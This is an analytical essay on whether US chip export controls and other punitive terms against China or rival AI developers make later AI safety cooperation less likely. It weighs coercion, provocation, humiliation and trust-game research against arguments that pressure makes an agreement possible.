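# Whether Punitive Terms Imposed on a Rival AI Developer or State Undermine Later Safety Cooperation

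## What punitive terms are and what safety cooperation asks of each side

A government or company that leads in artificial intelligence can impose one-sided terms that hurt a rival. It may also need that rival's help later, because an AI system that fails or falls into the wrong hands can do harm far outside the country that built it. Both issues arose in the same week in November 2026. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips remotely through data centres abroad. The rule took effect on the 19th, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same day, President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times'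 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

So the chip rule did not stop Beijing from asking for safety cooperation, though asking committed it to little. The reluctance that day came from the United States, which had imposed the rule. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. It is harder to say whether the chip rule, and the others before it, would make China more likely to refuse an agreement that required concessions, or to sign it and then cheat. The same question arises between companies.

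### What counts as punitive

Punitive terms are burdensome, one-sided conditions that one party imposes to punish a rival or keep it weak, and that go beyond what is needed to check compliance with an agreement. Safety cooperation is joint or parallel action to reduce shared AI dangers, ranging from incident warnings and shared testing methods to verified limits on development. A rival defects when it breaks a safety agreement, openly or in secret, or withholds cooperation it promised. Refusing to sign is a separate outcome, and it is harder to count because an agreement that was never made leaves no record of who blocked it.

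Verification is different from punitive terms, though people often confuse the two. Counting chips, admitting inspectors and keeping logs can be expensive and intrusive, but they are punitive only if they go further than the agreement needs. A penalty for a proven breach is also not punitive at first, because it responds to something the rival did under rules it knew. It becomes punitive if it stays in place after the rival is complying again.

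Denial is the difficult case, because a state that denies a capability to a rival for its own security wants to remove a particular danger, and the rival's losses are a side effect. US officials describe the chip controls this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, the legal limits on selling goods or services abroad, which here apply mainly to AI chips and the machines that make them. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule is meant to stop firms from getting around existing restrictions and to protect national security. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule exempts the recommender systems that shops and social media companies run. The exemption suggests some effort to aim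 at the dangerous uses.

But the same chips serve medicine, commerce and weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter controls to keep the largest possible lead over China. If the danger is the rival's general strength in AI, then removing the danger and keeping the rival weak are the same act, and the definition above cannot distinguish them.

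Chinese officials dispute the American description. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries without justification (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry had already called American chip measures discriminatory in June (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). The word "punitive" is also used outside Beijing. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a news report on the November rule, notes that Trump often turns to "punitive technology threats or action" before such summits.

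That report also suggests a more mundane motive, which is that the Commerce Department was rushing to look tough after news stories that it had ignored chip smuggling. Chen Hong of East China Normal University similarly blamed domestic pressure and power struggles between departments in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The people who draft a measure can therefore intend it as denial, even if its timing is political and the people who bear it see it as punishment. For some purposes only the harm to the rival matters, but for others it matters more why the rival thinks the harm was imposed.

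### The forms such terms take

The most familiar punitive term against a state is an embargo, and the United States has imposed a partial one on China. It has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022 and reinforced the controls a year later, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. It has also loosened the restrictions at times. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing license applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming denial, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

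A compute cap would limit the total computing power a rival may hold or use. No state is subject to one, but American rules already contain parts of the idea. The January policy limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US customers, according to the Federal Register. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November rule requires exporters to get a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined chip power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated by The Vanguard USA. Both limits apply to chips under American control, not to those that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers.

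No government has yet imposed harsher terms, such as making a rival state surrender its AI chips or open its data centres to one-sided inspection. A much stronger side might include such demands in an imposed settlement, whose terms it dictates after a conflict instead of negotiating. The closest thing to inspection now is a paperwork requirement. If the operator of a foreign data centre cannot or will not say who owns its customers, the exporter must treat that as a red flag and resolve it before shipping.

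Exclusion from benefits, by contrast, is well established. MacCarthy and Schonander list several cases. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024 to share research on AI risks, left China out. So did Project Glasswing, through which the American developer Anthropic helps some 150 organisations in 15 countries defend their software against attacks that its Mythos model made possible. Anthropic's chief executive also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. That refusal looks like denial, because Mythos finds unknown software flaws that an attacker could use. China's exclusion from the safety network is harder to explain as denial, because the network's stated purpose was to reduce risk.

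The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took the opposite approach. It promised advanced chips and models to places and organisations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The government did not enforce it and formally withdrew it in the November rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

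Companies face a parallel set of terms:

- **Blacklisting** exists. In October 2023 BIS put 13 Chinese chip-design entities on its Entity List, after which foundries needed a licence to supply them with chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The government can also pause such terms: the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that spread the restrictions to affiliates of listed firms.
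- **Loss of access to models** exists too. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, and it still limits the stronger one to approved American users. A developer can cut off a rival on its own initiative as well, for instance over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. US officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this without permission.
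- **Loss of chips** follows from the controls above, whether or not anyone has accused the particular firm of anything.
- **Loss of contracts** needs no new law, since any government or company can stop buying from a supplier.

### A ladder of safety cooperation

Cooperation on AI safety asks very different things of the weaker side depending on how far it goes.

| Rung | What the weaker side discloses | What it has to trust | What it gives up |
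|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warning | That a system failed, and roughly how | That the other side will not use the admission to justify new controls | Almost nothing |
| Shared testing methods | How it looks for dangerous abilities, and so which ones worry it | That the exchange is not a cover for spying | Little, if it would test anyway |
| Joint research | Working methods, perhaps the inside of its models | That partners will not turn the results against it | Some control over who uses the results |
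| Verified limits | Where its chips are and what they are running | That the stronger side keeps its own limits and leaves a compliant rival alone | Capability it could otherwise have built |

A joint declaration requires less than any of these. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither made his policy depend on the other's. After Shenzhen the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reported a similar understanding about AI in major military decisions. In the same interview he said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such declarations can evidently coexist with restrictions on chip sales, but that is weak evidence that more demanding cooperation could too.

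The US and Chinese governments have started with incident warning. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed in September to set up a safety channel. China already has experience with incident reporting, since all three of its AI regulations in force by early 2025 required some form of it, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025).

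In its commentary, RAND is much warier of the two rungs above. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train a model for them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system towards answers that people rate highly, will instil whatever values the system's owner prefers. Even interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. RAND considered it safer to discuss incident reporting and risk management and leave the technical work alone. It concedes that Chinese researchers would probably find most of the same techniques anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter.

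In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, the Carnegie Endowment's Sheehan (2026) puts shared testing methods near the centre of his plan. He argues that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to have it. In his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each side acts for its own reasons and neither has to trust the other's promises. He also allows for falling back on broader topics where technical detail is too risky, so his position is closer to RAND's than it first appears.

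Verified limits may be harder to agree on. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. McGuire wants talks to lead to constraints on China and modest ones on the United States, while MacCarthy and Schonander would keep any such bargain out of the dialogue. A limit that freezes each side at its current level is also harder for the weaker side to accept, because it keeps that side behind. If an embargo helped put it behind, the limit would make the embargo's effect permanent.

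All of these writers want chip controls kept out of the safety talks, and McGuire maintains that even escalating the controls would not rule out cooperation. This is plausible for warnings and testing methods, because a government has its own reasons to avoid accidents. It is much less obvious for verified limits, where the weaker side has to believe that the stronger side will leave it alone if it complies. A claim that punitive terms "undermine cooperation" is therefore too vague to be useful unless it specifies the kind of cooperation.

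Routine contact between experts may still affect whether more demanding cooperation is possible later. During the Cold War, the United States shared permissive action links, devices that guard against unauthorised nuclear launches, with the Soviet Union. RAND's commentary credits earlier contact between experts for part of that success and blames the lack of such contact for the failure to do the same with China and Pakistan. If the same holds for AI, terms that end routine contact today could block an agreement years later, even if neither side resents the other.

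### Four ways terms could change later behaviour

The most obvious effect is to reduce what the rival can do. With fewer chips, it can run fewer large training projects and is less able to break out of a limit. But it may respond by building its own chip supply, which outsiders would know less about. Sheehan remarks on how inventive Chinese researchers have been with far less computing power.

Terms also change what the rival gains by complying. A standing burden applies even while the rival complies, so it gives the rival no reason to comply. A conditional penalty does give it a reason, because the penalty applies only if the rival breaks the agreement and ends when it returns to compliance.

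The rival will also want coercive assurance, a believable promise that it will be spared the threatened punishment if it complies. The political scientist Reid Pauly finds that what makes a threat believable tends to make the matching promise of restraint less believable, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. Guo complained that the November rule ran counter to "common understandings" between the two governments. If an understanding between leaders does not prevent new controls, Chinese officials may doubt that a safety agreement would. American officials can answer that the rule only closes a gap in controls everyone knew about.

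The last factor is the rival's feelings, such as resentment, humiliation or a wish to get even. Provocation is a threat or attack that raises the target's will to resist instead of lowering it. It often works through such feelings, though it can also work through fear. To show that resentment has a lasting effect of its own, one would need a rival that has recovered its strength, stands to gain from complying, believes the promises made to it and still refuses. Outward behaviour rarely settles this, because anger and warmth can both be useful to a state, as they were to Beijing in the week of Guo's protest. The day after the protest, Xi met Trump at the airport with a hug, and an economist in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* read the courtship as an effort to stop further export controls.

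The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suppose China has an AI accident and does not report it through the new channel. Its laboratories may be unable to diagnose the fault, or China may gain nothing by reporting it. Its officials may expect an admission to be used to justify the next chip rule, or they may be too angry to help. Technical help might solve the first problem, and a reward for reporting might solve the second. Officials who fear that an admission will be used against China need a credible promise that it won't be. Anger may persist despite all three measures.

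There are three views on whether punitive terms undermine later safety cooperation. The first is that punishment gives the rival lasting reasons to defect, so what the stronger side gains now makes later cooperation harder. The second is that pressure makes agreement possible, because a rival that is comfortable or catching up has little reason to accept limits. The third is that the design of the pressure matters more than the pressure itself. On this view, penalties can support cooperation if they depend on the rival's conduct and the stronger side is able to lift them. The three views disagree about whether grievance outlasts the terms that caused it, whether the rival would have negotiated without pressure, and whether a state that has built up a set of controls can convince others that it will remove them.

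## The view that punishment leaves lasting reasons to defect

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applied this view to AI in September 2026 in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao describes tit-for-tat measures that summer. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, officials in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled American systems, and Bessent floated sanctions against them. China's Commerce Ministry replied with talk of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The United States restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude.

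Xiao fears "a cycle of escalation" that could wreck the AI dialogue Trump and Xi agreed to in May. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, to stop presenting every AI development as a move in a contest, and to protect exchanges between technical experts. She doesn't ask Washington to lift its existing controls, and she faults Beijing for never publishing an agenda for the talks. In November the Commerce Department came close to doing what she had asked it not to do when it issued its remote-access rule in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

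The underlying argument predates that summer's quarrels. In May, Xiao (2026) warned in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that if governments treat every AI advance as zero-sum, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when they need it most. She also describes how distrust can make an accident worse. If an AI system fails and causes damage abroad, officials who already expect hostility may have little time to work out whether it was a malfunction or an attack.

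Xiao works at a Beijing institution and asks for something the Chinese government would like anyway, so her argument needs independent support. It also mostly concerns the weeks before a meeting. The full view is that punitive terms give the rival reasons to defect that outlast the terms, as critics of harsh peace treaties have claimed since Keynes attacked the Versailles settlement.

### Why pressure might stiffen a rival

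In the usual theory of coercion, a threat makes resistance worse for the target, so the target should resist less. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, argue that a threat also makes giving way worse, because a state that backs down under pressure can lose its reputation for standing firm, and its people may feel dishonoured.

On their account, a rival weighs what it would lose by conceding (V), plus the damage to its reputation and honour from conceding under pressure (R), against what it would lose by resisting (C). It resists when V + R is greater than C. A threat raises both R and C. If R rises by more than C, the threat makes the rival more determined to resist.

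Several things can raise R. One is grievance, the wish to hit back at someone who has done harm. Dafoe and colleagues treat this as close to universal, citing a study in which 57 of 60 tribes followed the principle of a life for a life. Another is domestic politics, since a leader who gives in to a foreign bully may be punished for it politically. The third is the expectation that one concession will invite more. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson warned that if the country were to "accept a single abatement of right", further humiliations would follow.

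Of these, only grievance is resentment in the ordinary sense. A government that felt no resentment could still refuse a limit on its AI chips because it expected a demand for a lower limit next year. It could also learn from the punishment that its interests conflict deeply with its rival's. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Trager, who argues that a state which discovers such a conflict may sensibly arm itself or look for new allies. If an embargo convinces Chinese officials that the United States wants permanent superiority, they have a lasting reason to distrust American promises. This version of the view, which doesn't require resentment, may be the strongest.

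### Experiments on provocation

Dafoe and colleagues tried to isolate the reputation-and-honour effect from effects of this other kind. In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave them a story about a dispute between the United States and China over military access to the East China Sea. They had registered the design and the analysis in advance. They assigned each person at random to one of five versions:

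- In the control version, nothing further happened.
- In the attack version, China deliberately shot down an American plane and killed the pilot.
- In the collision version, a Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes and hit the American one on the third, killing the pilot.
- In the near-miss version, the Chinese plane made the same passes but did not quite hit.
- In the accident version, an American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm.

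Respondents then said how far the United States should go to assert its claims, in terms of military force, economic cost, soldiers' lives and risk of war.

| Comparison | Would support using force | Would tolerate some economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Control, then attack | 40% to 64% | 57% to 66% |
| Near miss, then collision | 46% to 58% | 58% to 66% |
| Control, then storm accident | No significant change | No significant change |

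The attack also made people more willing to accept at least a low risk of war (58 percent, up from 42) and some military deaths (38 percent, up from 27). These effects were six to ten times larger than the effect of telling people that the American military was stronger or weaker than China's in the area.

The attack alone can't show whether respondents were moved by honour or by new information, because a deliberate attack is also evidence that China is aggressive. Comparing the collision with the near miss helps separate the two, since the Chinese pilot behaves the same way in both and only luck decides whether anyone dies. Respondents in these two groups held similar beliefs about China's military strength and intentions, yet those who read about the collision were more willing to use force. The increase was 12 points, half the increase from the attack, although the two comparisons start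 from different baselines. For military deaths and risk of war, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

A pilot's death in a storm did not harden opinion, which answers a separate objection that people simply hate to see a loss go to waste. The researchers also avoided two problems with historical examples such as Pearl Harbor by inventing the dispute and asking about willingness directly. In the historical cases, a worsening conflict may have caused both the provocation and the response, or the public may already have been ready to fight.

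This is good evidence that provocation exists, but it is less clear how much it applies to chip controls. Every large effect in the experiment involved a dead pilot, and the paper's historical survey also puts fatalities at the centre of provocation. Any deaths caused by an embargo are less visible. Still, the paper lists being explicit, public, intentional and disrespectful among the features that make an act provocative, and a published export rule has at least the first three. Demands alone can also provoke. In the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, French officials set off public fury by asking American diplomats for bribes. The researchers acknowledge that coercion must sometimes work, and that their experiment does not establish when harm hardens a population and when it makes people give in.

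### Leaders who have to answer for backing down

Neither Mechanical Turk respondents nor ordinary Chinese citizens make foreign policy, so the view needs some way for public anger to influence leaders. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked for one in China, using two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment built around American naval patrols in the South China Sea. They found that when leaders invoke a foreign provocation, the public disapproves more if those leaders then fail to take tough action. They argue that this holds whether the provocation is real, exaggerated, hypothetical or remembered.

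The result conflicts with the common belief that a foreign insult makes people rally round their government whatever it does. It also suggests how a punitive term could still affect cooperation after it ends. If Chinese officials spend several years denouncing American chip rules as coercion, those speeches may make it harder for them or their successors to sign an agreement that looks like a concession, even after Washington has withdrawn the rules.

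But leaders may also be able to calm a bellicose public. *Can China Back Down?*, a survey experiment in *International Security* on a hypothetical crisis between China and Japan, suggests that they could threaten economic sanctions instead of force, appeal to China's peaceful identity or accept mediation by the United Nations. An AI agreement should be easier to defend in such terms than a territorial retreat, since a government can describe a safety limit as responsible leadership. Many details of an AI agreement would also be too technical, or too secret, for the public to judge.

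According to a summary from the Rising Powers Initiative, five surveys of Chinese attitudes found that elites and active internet users were even more inclined than the general public to want the government to rely on military strength. Leaders are therefore not necessarily more restrained than the public. However, the elites surveyed may not share the views of the few people who would decide whether to accept limits on AI, and people can favour military strength in general without wanting to break a particular agreement.

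### Humiliation and delay

The experiments measure what people think within minutes of reading a story, so they don't show that any effect lasts. For evidence of longer-term effects, the view relies heavily on the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart, who studies how states behave in the years after a defeat or a public slight. Her book *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020) links Germany's conduct after the First World War to a wider pattern in which humiliated states turn to aggression to restore their image at home and abroad. She defines humiliation as what people feel when they believe their country has lost standing it deserved to keep. A rapid defeat by a weaker state can cause it, as can being denied rights that a country of that rank expects.

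*Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022), a set of reviews of Barnhart's book, reports her finding that states that had suffered a military defeat were 42 percent more likely to start a conflict in the following ten years than states that had not. "Conflict" covers everything from threats and shows of force to war. Barnhart's article *The Consequences of Defeat* (2021) adds that defeated states are also more aggressive than winners and than states that fought to a draw, and that they turn on both the victor and countries that had nothing to do with the defeat.

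In *The Consequences of Defeat*, Barnhart weighs five explanations for aggression after a defeat and finds support for two, revenge and the wish to rebuild a reputation. Neither explains why a defeated state would attack a weaker country that played no part in the defeat. Barnhart argues that beating any country, even a bystander, helps restore the defeated state's status, and that a weak opponent is less likely to inflict a second embarrassment. After about twenty years, great powers are more likely to direct their aggression at third parties, while minor powers tend to target the state that beat them.

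Delay fits the same explanation, since a humiliated country doubts itself and has to recover before it can risk another failure. Barnhart's main example is France, which lost to Prussia in 1871 and annexed Tunis in 1881. After Britain moved into Egypt alone in 1882, France claimed part of the Congo. A humiliated state may also respond without force, by withdrawing for a time, demanding an apology, or acquiring things that mark a leading power, such as nuclear weapons or a space programme.

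For AI, this last response may matter more than war. A frontier AI system is an obvious candidate for a status symbol, and a compute cap would forbid an achievement that could restore a humiliated country's standing. Barnhart regards treaties that fix lasting restrictions and an inferior rank on the loser as particularly demoralising, and a one-sided cap would do both. The delay also means that a few quiet years under punitive terms would be weak evidence of what the rival will do later. On the other hand, if great powers mostly take their humiliation out on third parties, an agreement with the country that humiliated them might survive. In the 1880s, France expanded in Africa rather than attacking Germany to get Alsace-Lorraine back.

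Barnhart's reviewers admire the book but doubt that she has isolated the effect of humiliation. Michael Masterson points out that her statistics use defeats and lost territory as proxies for humiliation. Wars also change a country's population, economy, politics and alliances, and any of these could lead to later conflict. Her case studies all end in aggression, so they can't show what similar countries do without humiliation. Joseph Parent observes that several European empires scrambled for African colonies, but only France had lost the Franco-Prussian War. He adds that almost any self-assertion over several decades could count as a response to humiliation, which makes the theory hard to disprove. An earlier H-Diplo/ISSF review questions whether her account explains why France waited a decade before taking Tunisia.

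She has some replies. Kathleen Powers notes that conflict becomes more likely when a state has lost to a weaker opponent, which wounded pride explains more easily than unfinished war aims do. Leaders in the French and Soviet cases also spoke of humiliation when arguing for action, though Parent warns that politicians have good reason to use such language whether or not they feel humiliated.

Masterson's example from China suggests that later politicians have some choice over which injuries a country remembers. People usually date China's "century of national humiliation" from the First Opium War in 1839, but the slogan "never forget national humiliation" became popular only in 1915, more than 70 years later. A lasting grievance is therefore less certain than the view assumes, but also harder for the side that caused it to control. Even if Washington lifts a rule, it can't decide how a Chinese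 leader will describe that rule in 2040.

More fundamentally, Barnhart counts militarised disputes rather than broken agreements. A state can be more aggressive in general while keeping the promises that suit it.

### Fines in the laboratory

Experiments with money bear more directly on the question of broken promises, because they can measure how much people cooperate with and without a threat of punishment. *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003) reports a trust game played by students at the University of Bonn. Two anonymous players, an investor and a trustee, each start with 10 units of money. The investor sends any amount T to the trustee, and the experimenter triples it. The investor also states how much he wants back. The trustee then returns any amount B, from nothing to the whole tripled sum. The investor ends with 10 − T + B and the trustee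 with 10 + 3T − B.

The investor and trustee played only once, so a selfish trustee would return nothing, and an investor who expected that would send nothing. In one version of the game, the investor could not punish the trustee. In another, he could announce in advance that he would fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than he had asked for. He could also choose not to use the fine, and the trustee knew his choice.

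| | No fine available | Fine available, investor waived it | Investor imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of players | 24 | 15 | 30 |
| Share of tripled sum returned | 40.6% | 47.6% | 30.3% |
| Investor's earnings, in units | 11.3 | 13.8 | 9.2 |

Investors who threatened a fine got less back and earned less. They had also sent less, but the difference remained after Fehr and Rockenbach adjusted for this. Investors who could have threatened a fine but chose not to got the highest returns, so the gap between the last two columns reflects both lower returns for threatening and higher returns for restraint.

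The threat of a fine did far more damage to voluntary cooperation when investors asked for more than a fair share. Returning two-thirds of the tripled sum leaves both players equally well off. When investors asked for that much or less, the threat lowered returns from 43 to 35.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When they asked for more, it lowered returns from 60.1 to 22 percent, and nearly half of the trustees sent back nothing.

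In a second experiment, Fehr and Rockenbach showed 50 new investors how trustees had behaved with and without the fine. Although the fine had backfired, 34 of them still threatened to use it. They seem to have wanted cheats to suffer, even at some expense to themselves. A government could likewise keep punishing a rival after its own analysts had warned that the punishment was backfiring.

Fehr and Simon Gächter had earlier found the opposite effect. In their public-goods game, members of a group decide how much to pay into a common pool that benefits everyone, and each does better by letting the others pay. After seeing what the others gave, players can spend some of their own money to fine them. Players did so, though someone who cared only about money would not, and the fines kept contributions up.

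The two games differ in more than one respect:

- In the public-goods game the fine follows a contribution that everyone can see, whereas the trust-game investor threatens before the trustee has done anything.
- A player who fines a free-rider pays for it, and the rest of the group gains from better behaviour. The trust-game investor threatens for free. He never receives the fine, but he alone gains if the threat makes the trustee return more.
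- The common pool is something all the players share, while the investor sets his demand alone and may set it unfairly.
- Fehr and Gächter's players go on to further rounds, so a fine can teach them something. The trustee decides once.

Fehr and Rockenbach think the moral legitimacy of the fine explains most of the difference. An embargo that a country imposes to preserve its lead resembles the investor's greedy threat. A penalty for breaking limits that bind everyone would be closer to punishment in the common pool.

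*When Punishment Fails* (Houser, Xiao and colleagues, 2005) makes it harder to attribute the result to resentment. Houser and colleagues ran the trust game with 532 people at George Mason University. In one version, the investor chose whether to threaten a $4 fine. In the other, the experimenters drew envelopes to decide which trustees would face it, and the investors did not know about the fine until the trustees had decided. If trustees cut their returns because they resent being threatened, the random fine should reduce returns less. But when the request was fair, trustees under threat returned about 32 percent in both versions.

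The size of the fine relative to the request did matter. When investors asked for less than $8, the threat raised average returns from 26 to 43.4 percent of the tripled sum. When they asked for more, returns fell from 29.5 to 22 percent. That drop could be chance, but the most common choice under these weak threats was to send back nothing. Houser and colleagues suggest that a fine shifts people from asking what would be decent to working out what pays. On this account, a weak fine does the most damage because it removes the moral motive without supplying enough of a financial one.

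Trustees returned only about 12 percent when they faced an unfair request and a randomly assigned fine, so unfair requests reduced cooperation even when nobody had chosen the threat. This supports Fehr and Rockenbach on unfair demands, but a threat attached to a fair request seems to reduce cooperation because trustees calculate whether refusing is worth the fine. A rival that drops its safety commitments after weak sanctions may therefore have decided that it gains more by accepting the sanctions than by complying. Both experiments used students playing for small sums over less than two hours, and governments probably begin with less goodwill to lose.

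### When provocation helps a bargain

*Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) argues that threats provoke their targets but don't necessarily make agreement harder. In its mathematical model, a challenger signals that it is determined, and the signal makes the target more determined to resist. A challenger that doesn't care much about the dispute won't want to provoke a tougher opponent, so only a determined one is likely to take the risk. The target can therefore believe the signal, and may make a better offer than if the challenger had kept quiet. The paper illustrates this with the Agadir Crisis of 1911, in which Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and later settled with France.

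The model weakens the inference that angering a rival makes a deal less likely. American chip controls cost American companies sales in China and provoke Beijing, so Chinese officials might read them as a sign of how serious Washington is. But the model is about reaching a bargain in a crisis, and the claim here is about what happens afterwards. A target that gave way because it believed the threat may look for a way out once the danger has passed. Provocation can also lead to unwanted escalation. *Tying The Adversary's Hands* (2018), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, develops a theory of how this happens and examines China's 1962 war with India and its 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union.

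### Telling resentment from interest

Defection that hurts the defector may be a sign of resentment, but the harm alone doesn't prove it. A government may sensibly accept a loss today to build a reputation for not being pushed around. Secrecy helps rule out that motive, because defiance that no one sees can't build a reputation. Suppose a state secretly ignores a warning about a fault in its own AI systems, gains no capability by doing so, and ignores it only because an old enemy sent it. That would be hard to explain by self-interest. A state that secretly trains a larger model than an agreement allows is much weaker evidence of resentment, since it gets the model.

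The trust game offers a small version of this test. A trustee who must pay a $4 fine unless he returns $3 loses $1 more by refusing than by complying, and he gains no reputation by refusing because the game is anonymous and played once. Houser and colleagues found that most trustees under severe threats returned what the investor wanted, which suggests that pure spite was not the usual response. But their severe category includes requests of up to $8, and a selfish trustee would rather pay the fine than return more than $4, so the refusals in that group reflect both spite and self-interest.

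Defection that continues after the punisher has lifted the terms would be stronger evidence, provided the rival doesn't expect them to return. Fear of new sanctions can outlast the old ones, and outside observers can't distinguish it from a grudge. The test therefore depends on coercive assurance, a credible promise that the rival won't be punished if it complies. Another test is to compare how the rival treats different partners. If it accepts a testing protocol from Singapore and rejects the same one from the United States, the partner's identity affects its decision. The reason could still be mistrust, so the comparison is most useful for cooperation that needs little trust, such as receiving warnings. It would also need an end date set in advance, because Barnhart's theory allows for ten or twenty years of quiet, and almost any country will do something that looks like revenge over that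 long a period.

Apologies provide another test, because they can change how a rival feels without changing what it may buy or build. Dafoe and colleagues list several that eased tensions, including those after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. If a government dropped insulting language but kept every chip restriction, and the rival then resumed reporting incidents, resentment would be the most likely explanation for the earlier refusal. Some doubt would remain, since the rival also learns something from an apology about what the other side intends to do next.

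## The view that pressure makes an agreement possible

Chris McGuire wants an AI safety agreement with China and thinks tighter chip controls are the way to get one. He led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and before that was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He made his case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, shortly before the May 2026 Beijing summit.

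### McGuire's argument

McGuire accepts that the United States and China share some dangers, such as a terrorist using an AI model to build a biological weapon, and he expects that they will eventually have to cooperate against them. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States. He puts China eight months behind and says its leaders believe they can close the gap. He expects them to refuse a limit on AI development, or to accept it and cheat, because it would stop them from catching up. He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

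For an agreement to work, in his view, China would have to stop believing it can catch up, and it would have to fear what the United States would do if it cheated. McGuire considers three policies:

1. The United States could loosen its controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its promises. He rejects this because it stakes American security on Chinese goodwill.
2. It could apply "maximum pressure", tightening the controls to widen its lead.
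3. It could leave things as they are and wait for AI's equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow signed their first crisis hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months of that crisis. He rejects this because it depends on a disaster frightening enough to change Beijing's mind.

He chooses maximum pressure. Chinese firms still buy American chips, smuggle them or rent them through the cloud, and he estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Closing those routes could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If China were that far behind, it would see American AI as a grave threat and might accept limits on itself in exchange for even modest limits on the United States. It would also be more likely to comply, because superior American models would help Washington detect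 and punish cheating. Until then, he would keep any talks narrow and leave export controls out of them.

The claim about detection is the least developed part of the argument. McGuire says nobody could verify an agreement today, but he doesn't explain how better models would find a hidden data centre or a disguised training run. A bigger lead could make punishment more frightening without making cheating easier to detect.

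In September he added a historical argument in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (2026). He writes that no state behind in a strategically vital technology has accepted limits on it before concluding that it had lost the race. His main example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, under which the Soviet Union scrapped 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev signed after deciding that his country couldn't afford to keep competing. This condition is harder to meet than an 18-month lead, because a Chinese leader could be two years behind and still expect to catch up. McGuire put the American lead at six months to a year, so it had not clearly grown since the spring.

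### Anthropic and the Treasury Secretary

In *2028* (2026), a policy paper published during the Beijing summit, Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks the prospects for them are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and curbs distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

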